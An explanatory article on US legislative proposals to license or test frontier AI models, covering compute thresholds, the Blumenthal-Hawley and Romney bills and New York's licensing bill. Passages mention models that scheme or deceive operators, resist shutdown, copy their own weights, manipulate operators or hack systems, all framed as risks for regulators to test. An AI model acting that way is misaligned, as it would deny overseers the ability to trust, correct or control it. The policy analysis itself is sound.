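# Tiered licensing of frontier AI in United States legislative proposals

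## What an AI license would be, and where the idea came from

An AI license would be a government permission that a company needs to lawfully build, hold or release certain AI models. American law already requires this kind of permission for airlines, banks, drug makers and power plants. Since 2023, members of Congress and advocacy groups have drafted laws that would do something similar for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train at great expense. Many of the drafts are tiered, meaning they sort models or developers into classes and put heavier duties on each higher class. A small model might carry no duty, while the largest might need a permit. Not all proposals described as licensing have tiers, and some tiered proposals don't require a license at any level.

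### Can the government refuse?

People who argue about AI policy use several terms for government oversight of AI developers, and the terms are easy to confuse. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask whether the government can refuse a developer permission.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | Can the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish facts about the model | No |
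| Registration | Report the model or the company to an agency | No |
| Audit | Let an outside expert check its work against a standard | Not unless the law makes a passing audit a condition of release |
| Pre-deployment review | Give government testers the model before release | Only if the testers can forbid the release |
| License | Apply, and wait for approval | Yes |

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), defines licensing as a duty to apply for and receive approval before acting. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), contrasts licensing, which is meant to prevent a breach, with ordinary enforcement, which punishes one after it happens. The timing matters a great deal for AI because a model is a file, and a fine cannot recover copies once they have spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers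 apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it). Within a week users had posted copies on several websites.

"Registration" is the label in the table that misleads most often. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) describes a registry that she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed in July 2023. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data went into a model, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew of the model's capabilities and risks. It would not have to meet any standard or pass any test. But Hadfield would also penalize commercial buyers who failed to check that a model's registration was valid, and would let the government suspend a registration if a serious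 danger came to light, which would quickly halt use of the model. She calls this an "off-switch". Financial regulators already have one. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration and so end public trading in its stock. Although any developer could register, the power to suspend makes this registry much closer to a license than its name suggests.

Whether a review or audit amounts to a license also depends on the details of the statute. If a statute forbids release until a government laboratory has tested and approved the model, the review is a license, whatever the statute calls it. A laboratory that can only advise cannot stop the developer from releasing the model. Guha and colleagues warn that an audit may become a rubber stamp where standards are loose and the developer pays the auditor.

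### What a license could cover

A government could require a license at almost any stage from chip manufacturing to public release. LawAI, a legal research group, has described a regime that would track and license critical hardware components as well as models. A robust version would almost certainly need new legislation, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), proposed licensing data center operators, who would have to show adequate cybersecurity and physical security. Operators could then help check that customers held the right licenses, and might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

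Developers could also need a license to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to protect its models against theft and assess the risks before starting a new training run. They argue that a model can do harm before it is released, because thieves can steal it, staff can leak it, and the company may use it internally for months or never intend to sell access. They point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights.

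A license to possess weights would resemble the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register, follow handling rules and submit to inspection. A license to release a model would resemble drug approval. Most people who talk about AI licensing mean this kind, but it would not cover a model that the company keeps internal.

Lawmakers must also decide whether to license each model or the company that develops it. Licensing each model would require the agency to review every new product, and developers update their products constantly. Licensing the company would be less work, but revoking the license could shut down a whole business over one bad model, so an agency may hesitate to do it. A third option is to license only the auditors who check developers, though the government could not then block a model by refusing it a license.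 Guha and colleagues recommend government oversight of AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies.

### What tiers add

A single threshold subjects every model above it to the full requirements and exempts the rest. A low threshold can overwhelm small developers with paperwork, while a high one can leave the government unaware of a dangerous model. A graduated regime can place light requirements on many developers while requiring only a few to obtain a license that the government could deny.

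The familiar American example is medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns to one of three classes. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes how the requirements increase with each class. Class I devices, which carry low to moderate risk, face only general controls. Class II devices also face special controls suited to the type of device. Class III devices, which carry high risk, require premarket approval from the FDA.

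Anderljung and colleagues sketched a ladder of this sort for AI, with four steps that depend on an assessment of the model's risks:

- If severe risks to public safety are extremely unlikely, frontier rules add no restrictions.
- If assessors find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer keeps the weights from high-risk parties and watches for trouble. After perhaps twelve months without any, the model can move down a step.
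- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer releases the model behind safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). Their example is an assistant that can help create vaccines but could also, without safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape one.
- If nobody can contain the severe risks with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model, secures it against theft and considers deleting it.

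Several developers have since written their own similar safety levels. Assigning a level requires testing a model, but no model exists yet when training starts. A law that applies from that point must therefore sort projects by a feature that officials can know in advance.

### Measuring a model by its training compute

The feature that American bills most often use is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one such operation. A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

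training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about four operations more. (Some models use only a portion of their parameters on any one token, and for those the formula counts only that portion.)

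Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A common compute threshold in American proposals is 10^26 FLOP, about sixteen times as much. A developer using the same text would need a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach it.

The training threshold is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a data center works. Policy writers confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, explains the threshold as a per-second figure. A data center running continuously at 10^20 FLOP/s would need a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

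Compute appealed to lawmakers as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the compute before paying for the run. Capabilities are much harder to predict. Anderljung and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous, and they propose a very high compute threshold as a first way to identify candidates. A high threshold also exempts nearly all other developers, and the runs that cross it need large data centers, which are hard to hide. Hadfield justifies a threshold at the frontier differently. Her registry would have started just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government lacked knowledge of models past that point, and she did not claim that the risk also began there.

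The weaknesses of compute thresholds were clear from the start. Smith called compute a "tractable proxy" but expected it to become less useful as better algorithms got more from each operation, and he wanted governments to begin with it and soon move to thresholds based on capabilities. Guha and colleagues add that a developer could train several models just under the threshold and combine their outputs, and that a small model may still be powerful. These are strong objections to using compute as the final test of danger, but weaker objections to using it to decide whose models officials should look at first, provided that somebody keeps adjusting the threshold. It therefore matters a great deal whether a bill lets an agency change the threshold or fixes it in the statute.

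### The calls for licensing in 2023

Licensing became a serious proposal in Congress on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that day before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three concrete reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman first proposed an agency that would require a license for every project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could later revoke it. He also wanted independent audits and specific safety tests that a model must pass before release. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, asked for a safety review like the FDA's, in which the developer would have to show why the benefits outweigh the harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology,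 and noted that existing agencies could already act. Senator Lindsey Graham supported licensing. The law firm Pillsbury listed him with Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency.

Altman's proposal was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme for the far more powerful systems that might follow, not for models with the capabilities of that day. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities. The "or" leaves open whether the government could refuse anyone permission.

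Microsoft endorsed the call nine days later and added some detail. Smith listed likely conditions for a license: advance notice of large training runs, thorough risk assessments, testing by internal and external experts, and several checkpoints. The tiers in his "multitiered licensing regime" are layers of technology. Applications would mostly stay under existing law, while powerful models and the data centers that support them would need licenses. These tiers differ from the FDA's classes because a model would not move to a higher tier if it became more dangerous.

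*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July, with 24 authors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, not all of whom endorsed every claim. It was the fullest early treatment of licensing, and Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about the idea than the executives had been. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They feared that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and they wanted safety standards and expert regulators to come first. They warned that companies can easily capture an agency that knows less than they do.

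By November, Guha and colleagues had raised doubts that the government could run a licensing system soon. It would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards, which would take months if not years to set up, and fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs were choosing government work. They also noted that some of the companies asking for licensing already had the money and staff to comply, and might welcome a license that kept competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that benefits incumbents could still prevent a disaster. Guha and colleagues preferred mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, supervised auditors and perhaps a light registry.

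The companies' enthusiasm did not last. In May 2025, Altman and Smith appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, where Altman said that a requirement to vet AI systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). As of December 2026, no American statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model. A few states have passed laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. In June 2026, an executive order set up a federal pre-release review, which CSIS notes is voluntary.

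## The Blumenthal-Hawley proposals of 2023 and 2025

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led the hearing at which Altman called for a licensing requirement, and less than four months later they published a plan for one, without tiers. In 2025 they introduced a bill with neither a license nor tiers. It would require the largest developers to submit to government testing and leave Congress to decide about a license later.

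### The framework of September 2023

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* is a one-page list of things Congress should do, with no legislative language. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, dates it to September 7, 2023. In the copy from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, two kinds of company would have to register with a new, independent oversight body:

- companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, with GPT-4 as the example;
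- companies whose models serve high-risk purposes, with facial recognition as the example.

To hold a license, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and reporting adverse incidents.

The senators used "register" and "license" interchangeably. Since the license has conditions, the licensing body could presumably refuse a developer that did not meet them, which would make the scheme more than a registry. But the framework leaves open which activities would be illegal without a license. A company might need one before training a model, or only before selling access.

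A company that met either of the two entry conditions would have the same duties, so the conditions are not tiers. OpenAI and a small seller of facial recognition software would need the same four programs, and a model far more capable than GPT-4 would bring no duties beyond those for GPT-4. Elsewhere on the page, the senators proposed that companies using AI to make important decisions about people should have to give notice and allow a human review. Those duties depend on how a company uses a model and have no connection to the license.

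The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would work with other enforcers, and the senators wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules as well. The body would also track AI's economic effects, including those on employment, and keep a public database of models and serious incidents. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators intended to guard against capture (an agency coming to serve the industry it regulates) and against officials moving between the agency and the companies.

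### Support, and the worry about capture

Brad Smith of Microsoft called the framework "a strong and positive step". The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that later wrote its own licensing law, quoted him in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) and agreed. The group argued that Congress should not leave precautions to the companies' discretion because dangerous skills are too hard to predict.

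The Center for AI Policy also wanted the statute to include specific criteria for which models require a license, and the oversight body to adjust them as algorithms became more efficient. It suggested considering "effective compute", a measure in Anthropic's own safety policy that gives a developer's better algorithms the same weight as extra hardware. The group also wanted a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that detect fraud or forecast demand. This would have given the framework something close to a lower tier. It wanted the licensing body to consider how a developer protects its models from theft and whether those models could help someone write malware or design a bioweapon.

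The suspicion that big companies want licenses to keep rivals out has some force here. Smith, whose company Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, endorsed the framework, and the model the senators named was OpenAI's GPT-4.

Supporters have some answers in the framework itself. Conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder for a company to win over an official with the prospect of a job. People harmed by a model could sue its developer directly, so enforcement would not rest entirely on an agency that might become lenient, and state attorneys general might add another check. A fast track would spare many small firms. None of this closes the gap in knowledge that worried Anderljung and colleagues, so even officials with no conflict of interest may end up copying the companies' idea of an adequate test. The second entry condition is also a weak point because it would put the full cost of a license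 on small companies that sell high-risk products but have nothing to do with frontier models.

### New York's attempt to write a licensing statute

On October 27, 2023, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced a state bill, A8195, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2023). It combines licensing with tiers based on what systems do, and has no compute threshold. Ordinary AI systems would need no license. "High-risk" systems would need one to operate, and this long list includes AI that influences medical care, drives vehicles, scores credit, profiles people for advertising or assists a government agency's decisions. The bill would ban a further group, including systems that subliminally manipulate people into harm, unless the state runs or closely supervises the project. Knowingly operating a banned system would be a felony.

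New York's secretary of state could refuse a license based on the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness", criteria that assess the company and its people more than the model. A licensee would need written consent for each change that altered how its system made decisions or added features, although a change would normally count as approved if the secretary did not respond within thirty business days. Reviewing a full rewrite could take 180 business days, with an extension of up to 180 days. Each licensee would also need an ethics board of at least five outsiders, which would report every year on all possible uses of the system, however unlikely.

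The New York bill was a poor fit for frontier models. Nobody can list every possible use of a general-purpose chatbot. The bill's rules on changes applied to source code, but a model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, so a developer could arguably have retrained a model and changed it completely without touching the code. The bill also did little to prevent regulatory capture. Industry would have filled four of the sixteen seats on the council that advised on license applications, and state officials the rest, leaving none for independent experts. Vanel introduced a successor, *A 3356* (2025), in January 2025, and the bill tracker LegiList listed it in an Assembly committee a year later.

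### The 2025 bill

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on September 29, 2025. It replaces the independent oversight body in their 2023 proposal with the Department of Energy, and drops the conflict-of-interest rules and the entry condition for high-risk uses. One compute threshold remains, which covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

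A company becomes a "covered" developer if it designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, and taking steps to start the training run is enough to qualify. A startup that downloaded the weights of a model above the threshold and substantially modified it would have the same duties as the laboratory that trained it. The bill has no rule for adding up compute when a developer builds a new model from an older one.

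Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Covered developers would have two duties:

- They must "participate in the program".
- They must hand over what the Secretary of Energy asks for, which may include the code, the training data, the weights and details of how they trained the model.

The program's testers would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". This covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (deceiving the people who run the system) and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market. The testers would have to attack the model at least as well as they expect real jailbreakers (people who trick models into breaking their rules) to. Developers would then receive a formal report on the risks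 and safety measures identified.

The definitions are very broad. A model counts as out of control if it "behaves contrary to its instruction", which chatbots often do. Almost every model would meet this definition, so it would be unworkable as grounds for refusing a license, though it does less harm in a program that collects evidence.

The program's stated purpose is to collect evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, perhaps only 270 days after the program opens, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and address whether oversight requires a new agency. The secretary would update it at least once a year. The program would also draw up options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization".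 The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill handles its own threshold less well. The secretary may propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the change takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which requires a vote of both chambers and normally the president's signature. Most agency rules take effect unless Congress blocks them. The Center for AI Policy had asked for thresholds that the regulator could adjust. Without Congress's approval, the department could not require developers to take part if they learned to build dangerous models with 10^25 operations. It also could not raise the threshold if 10^26 became cheap enough for hundreds of harmless projects to cross it.

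### What would block a release

The bill bars developers from deploying a covered model unless they have complied with the bill's two duties. "Deploy" includes selling access and publishing the weights. The penalty for violating the duties or the ban is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

The bill requires companies to take part in testing, but it sets no passing grade and gives the secretary no power to forbid a release because of the results. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and gives the department everything it asks for. Even if the testers report that the model deceives its operators and tries to avoid shutdown, and recommend ways to contain it, the company can still release it. A company that refuses to hand over its model's weights cannot release the model, even if it is harmless. It also owes the fine even if it only uses the model internally,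 because refusing to take part is itself a violation.

The bill therefore bars release if a developer refuses to take part, but not if its system fails a test. In the terms used earlier, this is a compulsory government review without the power to refuse approval, so it is not a license. It also has no tiers, because every developer above the threshold has the same duties.

Much of the press coverage made the 2025 bill sound stricter than it was. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill sets no such criteria. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described "testing and approval" by the Energy Department. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that developers would have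 to show that the product complied with the program, but the bill requires compliance only from the developer. Hawley described the bill more accurately in a statement quoted by FedScoop, promising testing and oversight so that Congress and the public could "be better informed about potential risks".

The one ambiguity that favors the stricter reading is that the bill never defines "participate". A secretary could decide that a developer has not participated until the testers finish, and the bill gives the testers no deadline. Slow testing could then delay a release for months. A determined secretary might gain considerable leverage from this, but a developer could challenge the delay in court on the grounds that Congress included no approval step.

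The program could change companies' behavior even without a veto, because a developer that released a model despite an alarming report would be taking a legal risk if the model later caused harm. It is less clear how much the public would learn, since the bill calls for classified testing. The government would also gain substantial power to demand code, data and weights, which it has no general right to do today. Companies might reasonably worry about theft from a government laboratory that held several of the world's most valuable models.

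### Blackburn's draft and the push for a vote in 2026

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which covers chatbots, children's safety, copyright, layoffs and data centers. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) noted that the draft included several of Hawley's bills. One of them, S. 2938, appears almost word for word as the sixth part, with the same 10^26 threshold, daily fine, 360-day plan, seven-year limit and requirement that Congress approve a new threshold.

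Blackburn's draft does not sort models into tiers by risk, despite this part's heading, "Risk-Based Framework for AI Systems". The trigger for evaluation is still training compute, although the law firm Manatt, in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, described the central tool as "capability-triggered evaluation". Manatt also noted that Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft.

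The testing program drew both praise and criticism as part of the new draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, in an endorsement published by Senator Blackburn's office, called the provisions on model evaluation, accountability and the workforce a strong starting point for negotiation between the parties. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, attacked the draft in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), partly because it would have the Energy Department study nationalization. That provision came from S. 2938 and would only require the program to draft options, though it is fair to question why an evaluation program should do this.

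In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into public websites and other systems, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill, whose text had not changed since September 2025. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it and firm it up", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That aim is more modest than the license he had proposed three years earlier, and it matches what the bill would do.

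Blumenthal again urged support for the bill at a Senate hearing on September 30, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported. At the same hearing, Hawley promoted a different plan that he and Senator Chris Murphy were proposing, which would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under that plan, a company would not need permission to release a model, but it could face lawsuits or prosecution afterwards.

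## The Romney framework and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a license without tiers in September 2023. On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R), Jerry Moran (R), Jack Reed (D) and Angus King (I) proposed a tiered license in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The tier would determine how widely a developer could share its model. When the four senators turned the plan into a bill that December, they dropped the tiers and the word "license", but the bill would still have let the government forbid a release.

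### The framework of April 2024

The senators wanted to stop AI from helping people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They left fraud, bias, disinformation and job losses to other legislation. They conceded in their letter that a dedicated person, particularly one with expertise, could already find much of the dangerous information online. They worried more about a single tool that would gather it and explain it to people with no training.

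The framework would cover a model only if it met both of these conditions:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations;
- it is either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report such models to the Commerce Department but did not require a license. Under the framework, a small model built to design toxins would be exempt because of its low compute, and a huge model that only generates video might be exempt because of its purpose. No model on the market at the time seems to have met both conditions. The framework covered only models "still yet to be developed", according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How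 many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above the threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

The duties would begin with companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power, which would report big purchases or heavy use to the overseer and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Developers would notify the overseer before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They could train a model without permission but would need a license to release it. The evaluation for that license would cover only the safeguards against the four risks.

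The tiers apply at this last stage. A low-risk model could receive a license for open release, while a riskier one might receive a license only for vetted customers or limited public use. Every covered developer would go through the same evaluation, and the result would determine who could use the model, whereas the FDA's device classes determine how much a manufacturer must do before it can sell a product.

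There is a good technical reason to tier licenses by breadth of release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut off those who abuse it, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from smarter-than-human AI, told Romney's office in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough. Anyone with the weights can quickly and cheaply undo that training, so MIRI recommended treating an open-weight model as if it had no such training. A model may therefore be acceptable behind a company's safeguards but too dangerous to release for download, and a tiered license would let the government permit only the hosted version.

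*Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, noted that the framework contained few specifics. The senators did not define low or higher risk. They described no tier for models too dangerous for even vetted customers, although a license normally implies that the government can refuse one. Nor did they say whether a model could change tiers, for example after someone found a way around its safeguards.

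They also left open who would issue the licenses, and offered four candidates:

- a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for threats to national security;
- the Commerce Department, through its standards institute and its export control bureau;
- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information;
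- a new agency.

### How the December bill would have worked

The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024. It expired when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired at the same time.

The bill placed oversight in a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. It borrowed from the interagency option by having eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency, each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) described a team of 50 technical experts, but 50 is the bill's cap on staff hired outside the ordinary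 civil service rules, so the whole staff could be larger.

A developer's path to release would have these steps:

1. Within a year of enactment, the under secretary designs an evaluation and a standard rubric for grading the results.
2. Before deployment, the developer runs the evaluation on its own model and sends the office the results with a written notice. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls this a "take-home test".
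3. The under secretary may open a review, which must end within 90 days of the office's accepting the notice. Reviewers grade the results, decide whether the developer has done enough to reduce the risks and check that it has met its other duties under the bill. They can demand more material.
4. If the reviewers find that the model still poses insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, the under secretary may prohibit its deployment. The developer must hear of this within five days of the end of the review, with an explanation.
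5. The developer may ask for a second review, which the office must give priority and finish within 90 days. It may also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

A developer that lost at every stage would wait about nine months. It could wait longer, because the first deadline runs from the day the office accepts the notice, and the bill sets no time limit for accepting it. The bill gives developers no explicit right to challenge a prohibition in court, though they could presumably sue under general administrative law. In September 2026, Senate negotiators revived the idea of a power to block releases. They wanted to make the right to sue explicit, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but had not published a text.

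In the bill, "deploy" means releasing, selling or giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for years without triggering a review. Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model counts as a developer, but the bill does not explain when an updated model needs a new evaluation, which is a serious omission.

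The senators added a third condition to the two-part test from April, requiring that users in the United States can access the model. Read literally, the bill doesn't cover a model until Americans can use it, but the evaluation is supposed to happen before then. A court would probably read the condition to include models that a developer intends to offer to Americans.

### Measuring risk against a baseline

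The evaluation would have to show whether a model poses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks beyond a "baseline risk". The bill defines the baseline as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model.

If 5 in 100 people without training could work out how to produce a toxin using a search engine and older chatbots, and 8 in 100 could do it with a new model, the evaluation would count only the extra three. A developer would therefore not fail because its model could repeat information from a textbook. This answers an objection the senators had anticipated in April, that much of the information a chatbot provides is already in libraries and on the internet.

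The bill leaves the under secretary to decide how large an increase is acceptable and which "person" to test. A chatbot might greatly help a beginner but add nothing to a trained virologist's abilities, while a specialized biology model might do the reverse. An official could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing different test subjects.

The baseline would also rise as small models improved, because it includes help from any AI model below the threshold. Each new large model would then appear to add less risk. Help from other covered models would not count toward the baseline, so if four companies already sold models that could assist with a weapon, a fifth could not argue that its own model made no difference. This exclusion seems right for models that run on company servers, since otherwise one bad release would excuse all later ones. It makes less sense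 if one of the four companies has published its model's weights, because blocking the fifth model would then achieve little.

### If no review is opened

Section 8 of the bill requires only the evaluation and the notice before deployment, and section 9 forbids deployment only if the under secretary has prohibited it. If the office does not open a review, it cannot prohibit deployment, so the developer can proceed. Even if a review finds serious risks, the under secretary "may" prohibit deployment but does not have to.

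The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval", which the Center for AI Policy praised as friendly to business. The bill does not use the phrase but would have had roughly that effect. The review would amount to a license under the test used earlier, because the government could refuse approval. Unlike an ordinary license, such as the FDA's approval of a drug, it would let a developer release its model if the office did not respond.

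The bill has no waiting period either, so a developer could publish a model's weights the day after sending its notice, well before the 90 days were up. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap, since section 8 allows regulations on timelines, but would have needed to do so before the first open-weight release, because a later order could do nothing about published weights. The sponsors compared their review to CFIUS. Most foreign buyers can complete a deal without asking CFIUS, at the risk that the government later makes them sell. A late order can still undo the sale of a company, and it could make an AI developer shut off access to a model on its own servers.

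Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking any other rule in the bill, such as the duty to run the evaluation, would bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, even if the developer didn't know it was breaking the rule. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the requirements. A company that released its model without the evaluation would face fines and perhaps a court order but no prison sentence, because nobody had yet prohibited the model. In Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill, $1 million a day was the minimum fine rather than the maximum.

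### What changed between April and December

| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice |
| Before release | Evaluation and a license | Evaluation by the developer and a notice; government review is optional |
| The government's choice | How widely the developer may share the model | Whether to forbid deployment |
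| Computing power | Sellers and cloud companies report large purchases or use and vet customers | Chip sellers and cloud companies vet foreign customers; owners of large data centers report their locations |
| Changing the threshold | Regular re-evaluation, by a body not yet chosen | Commerce recommends changes to Congress |

The most important change was that the bill dropped the tiers, so the under secretary has no express power to approve a model for vetted customers only. The office might have reached a similar result informally if a developer returned after a prohibition with a plan to restrict access and the office accepted the restrictions as sufficient mitigation. But the bill does not make such a plan binding. If the developer later decided to publish the weights, the office would have to argue that this was a new deployment that needed its own evaluation and notice. The bill's definition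 of "deploy" supports that argument but does not settle it.

The sponsors did not explain why they dropped the tiered license. In the announcement from Hassan's office, Moran credited feedback from the technology industry, government and others, but he did not connect it to any particular change. Some companies had objected to licensing. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported in June that IBM opposed a licensing regime and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm instead. IBM also favored open models, which a license that restricted sharing would have hurt most. Any claim that IBM or anyone else persuaded the senators to remove the tiers would be a guess.

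Optional review has a practical advantage over a license for every model, because the office could have spent its time on the few models that looked dangerous. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI counts all versions built on one training run as one model, so an agency that had to approve each version would have many more to review.

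The fixed threshold would also have missed some capable models as training became more efficient. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes at least every two years, based on what models can do, but only Congress could make them. MIRI had asked for a regulator with the power to change the threshold, and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve three times in two years. By the next recommendation, a developer could match the abilities of a model just above the threshold with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations to the office.

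### Misuse and loss of control

MIRI called the framework an excellent first step but criticized it mainly for addressing only people who misuse AI. It wanted the senators to add "model autonomy", meaning harm that a model causes through its own behavior even when its users mean well. Its examples include a model that launches a cyberattack to obtain resources, copies its own weights to a less secure location or manipulates its operators. A model could do these things during training or internal use, so MIRI wanted developers to test for them throughout development. It also wanted outside audits because it thought companies should not evaluate their own work.

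The senators did not adopt the main recommendation, and their bill would have barred the office from acting on it alone. The under secretary "may not require" the evaluation to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The same restriction applies to the required standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. If officials suspected that a model was deceiving its developers or would resist being shut down, they could neither require the developer to test for that behavior nor prohibit the model because of it. They could only mention it in the studies of new risks that the office would send to Congress every two years.

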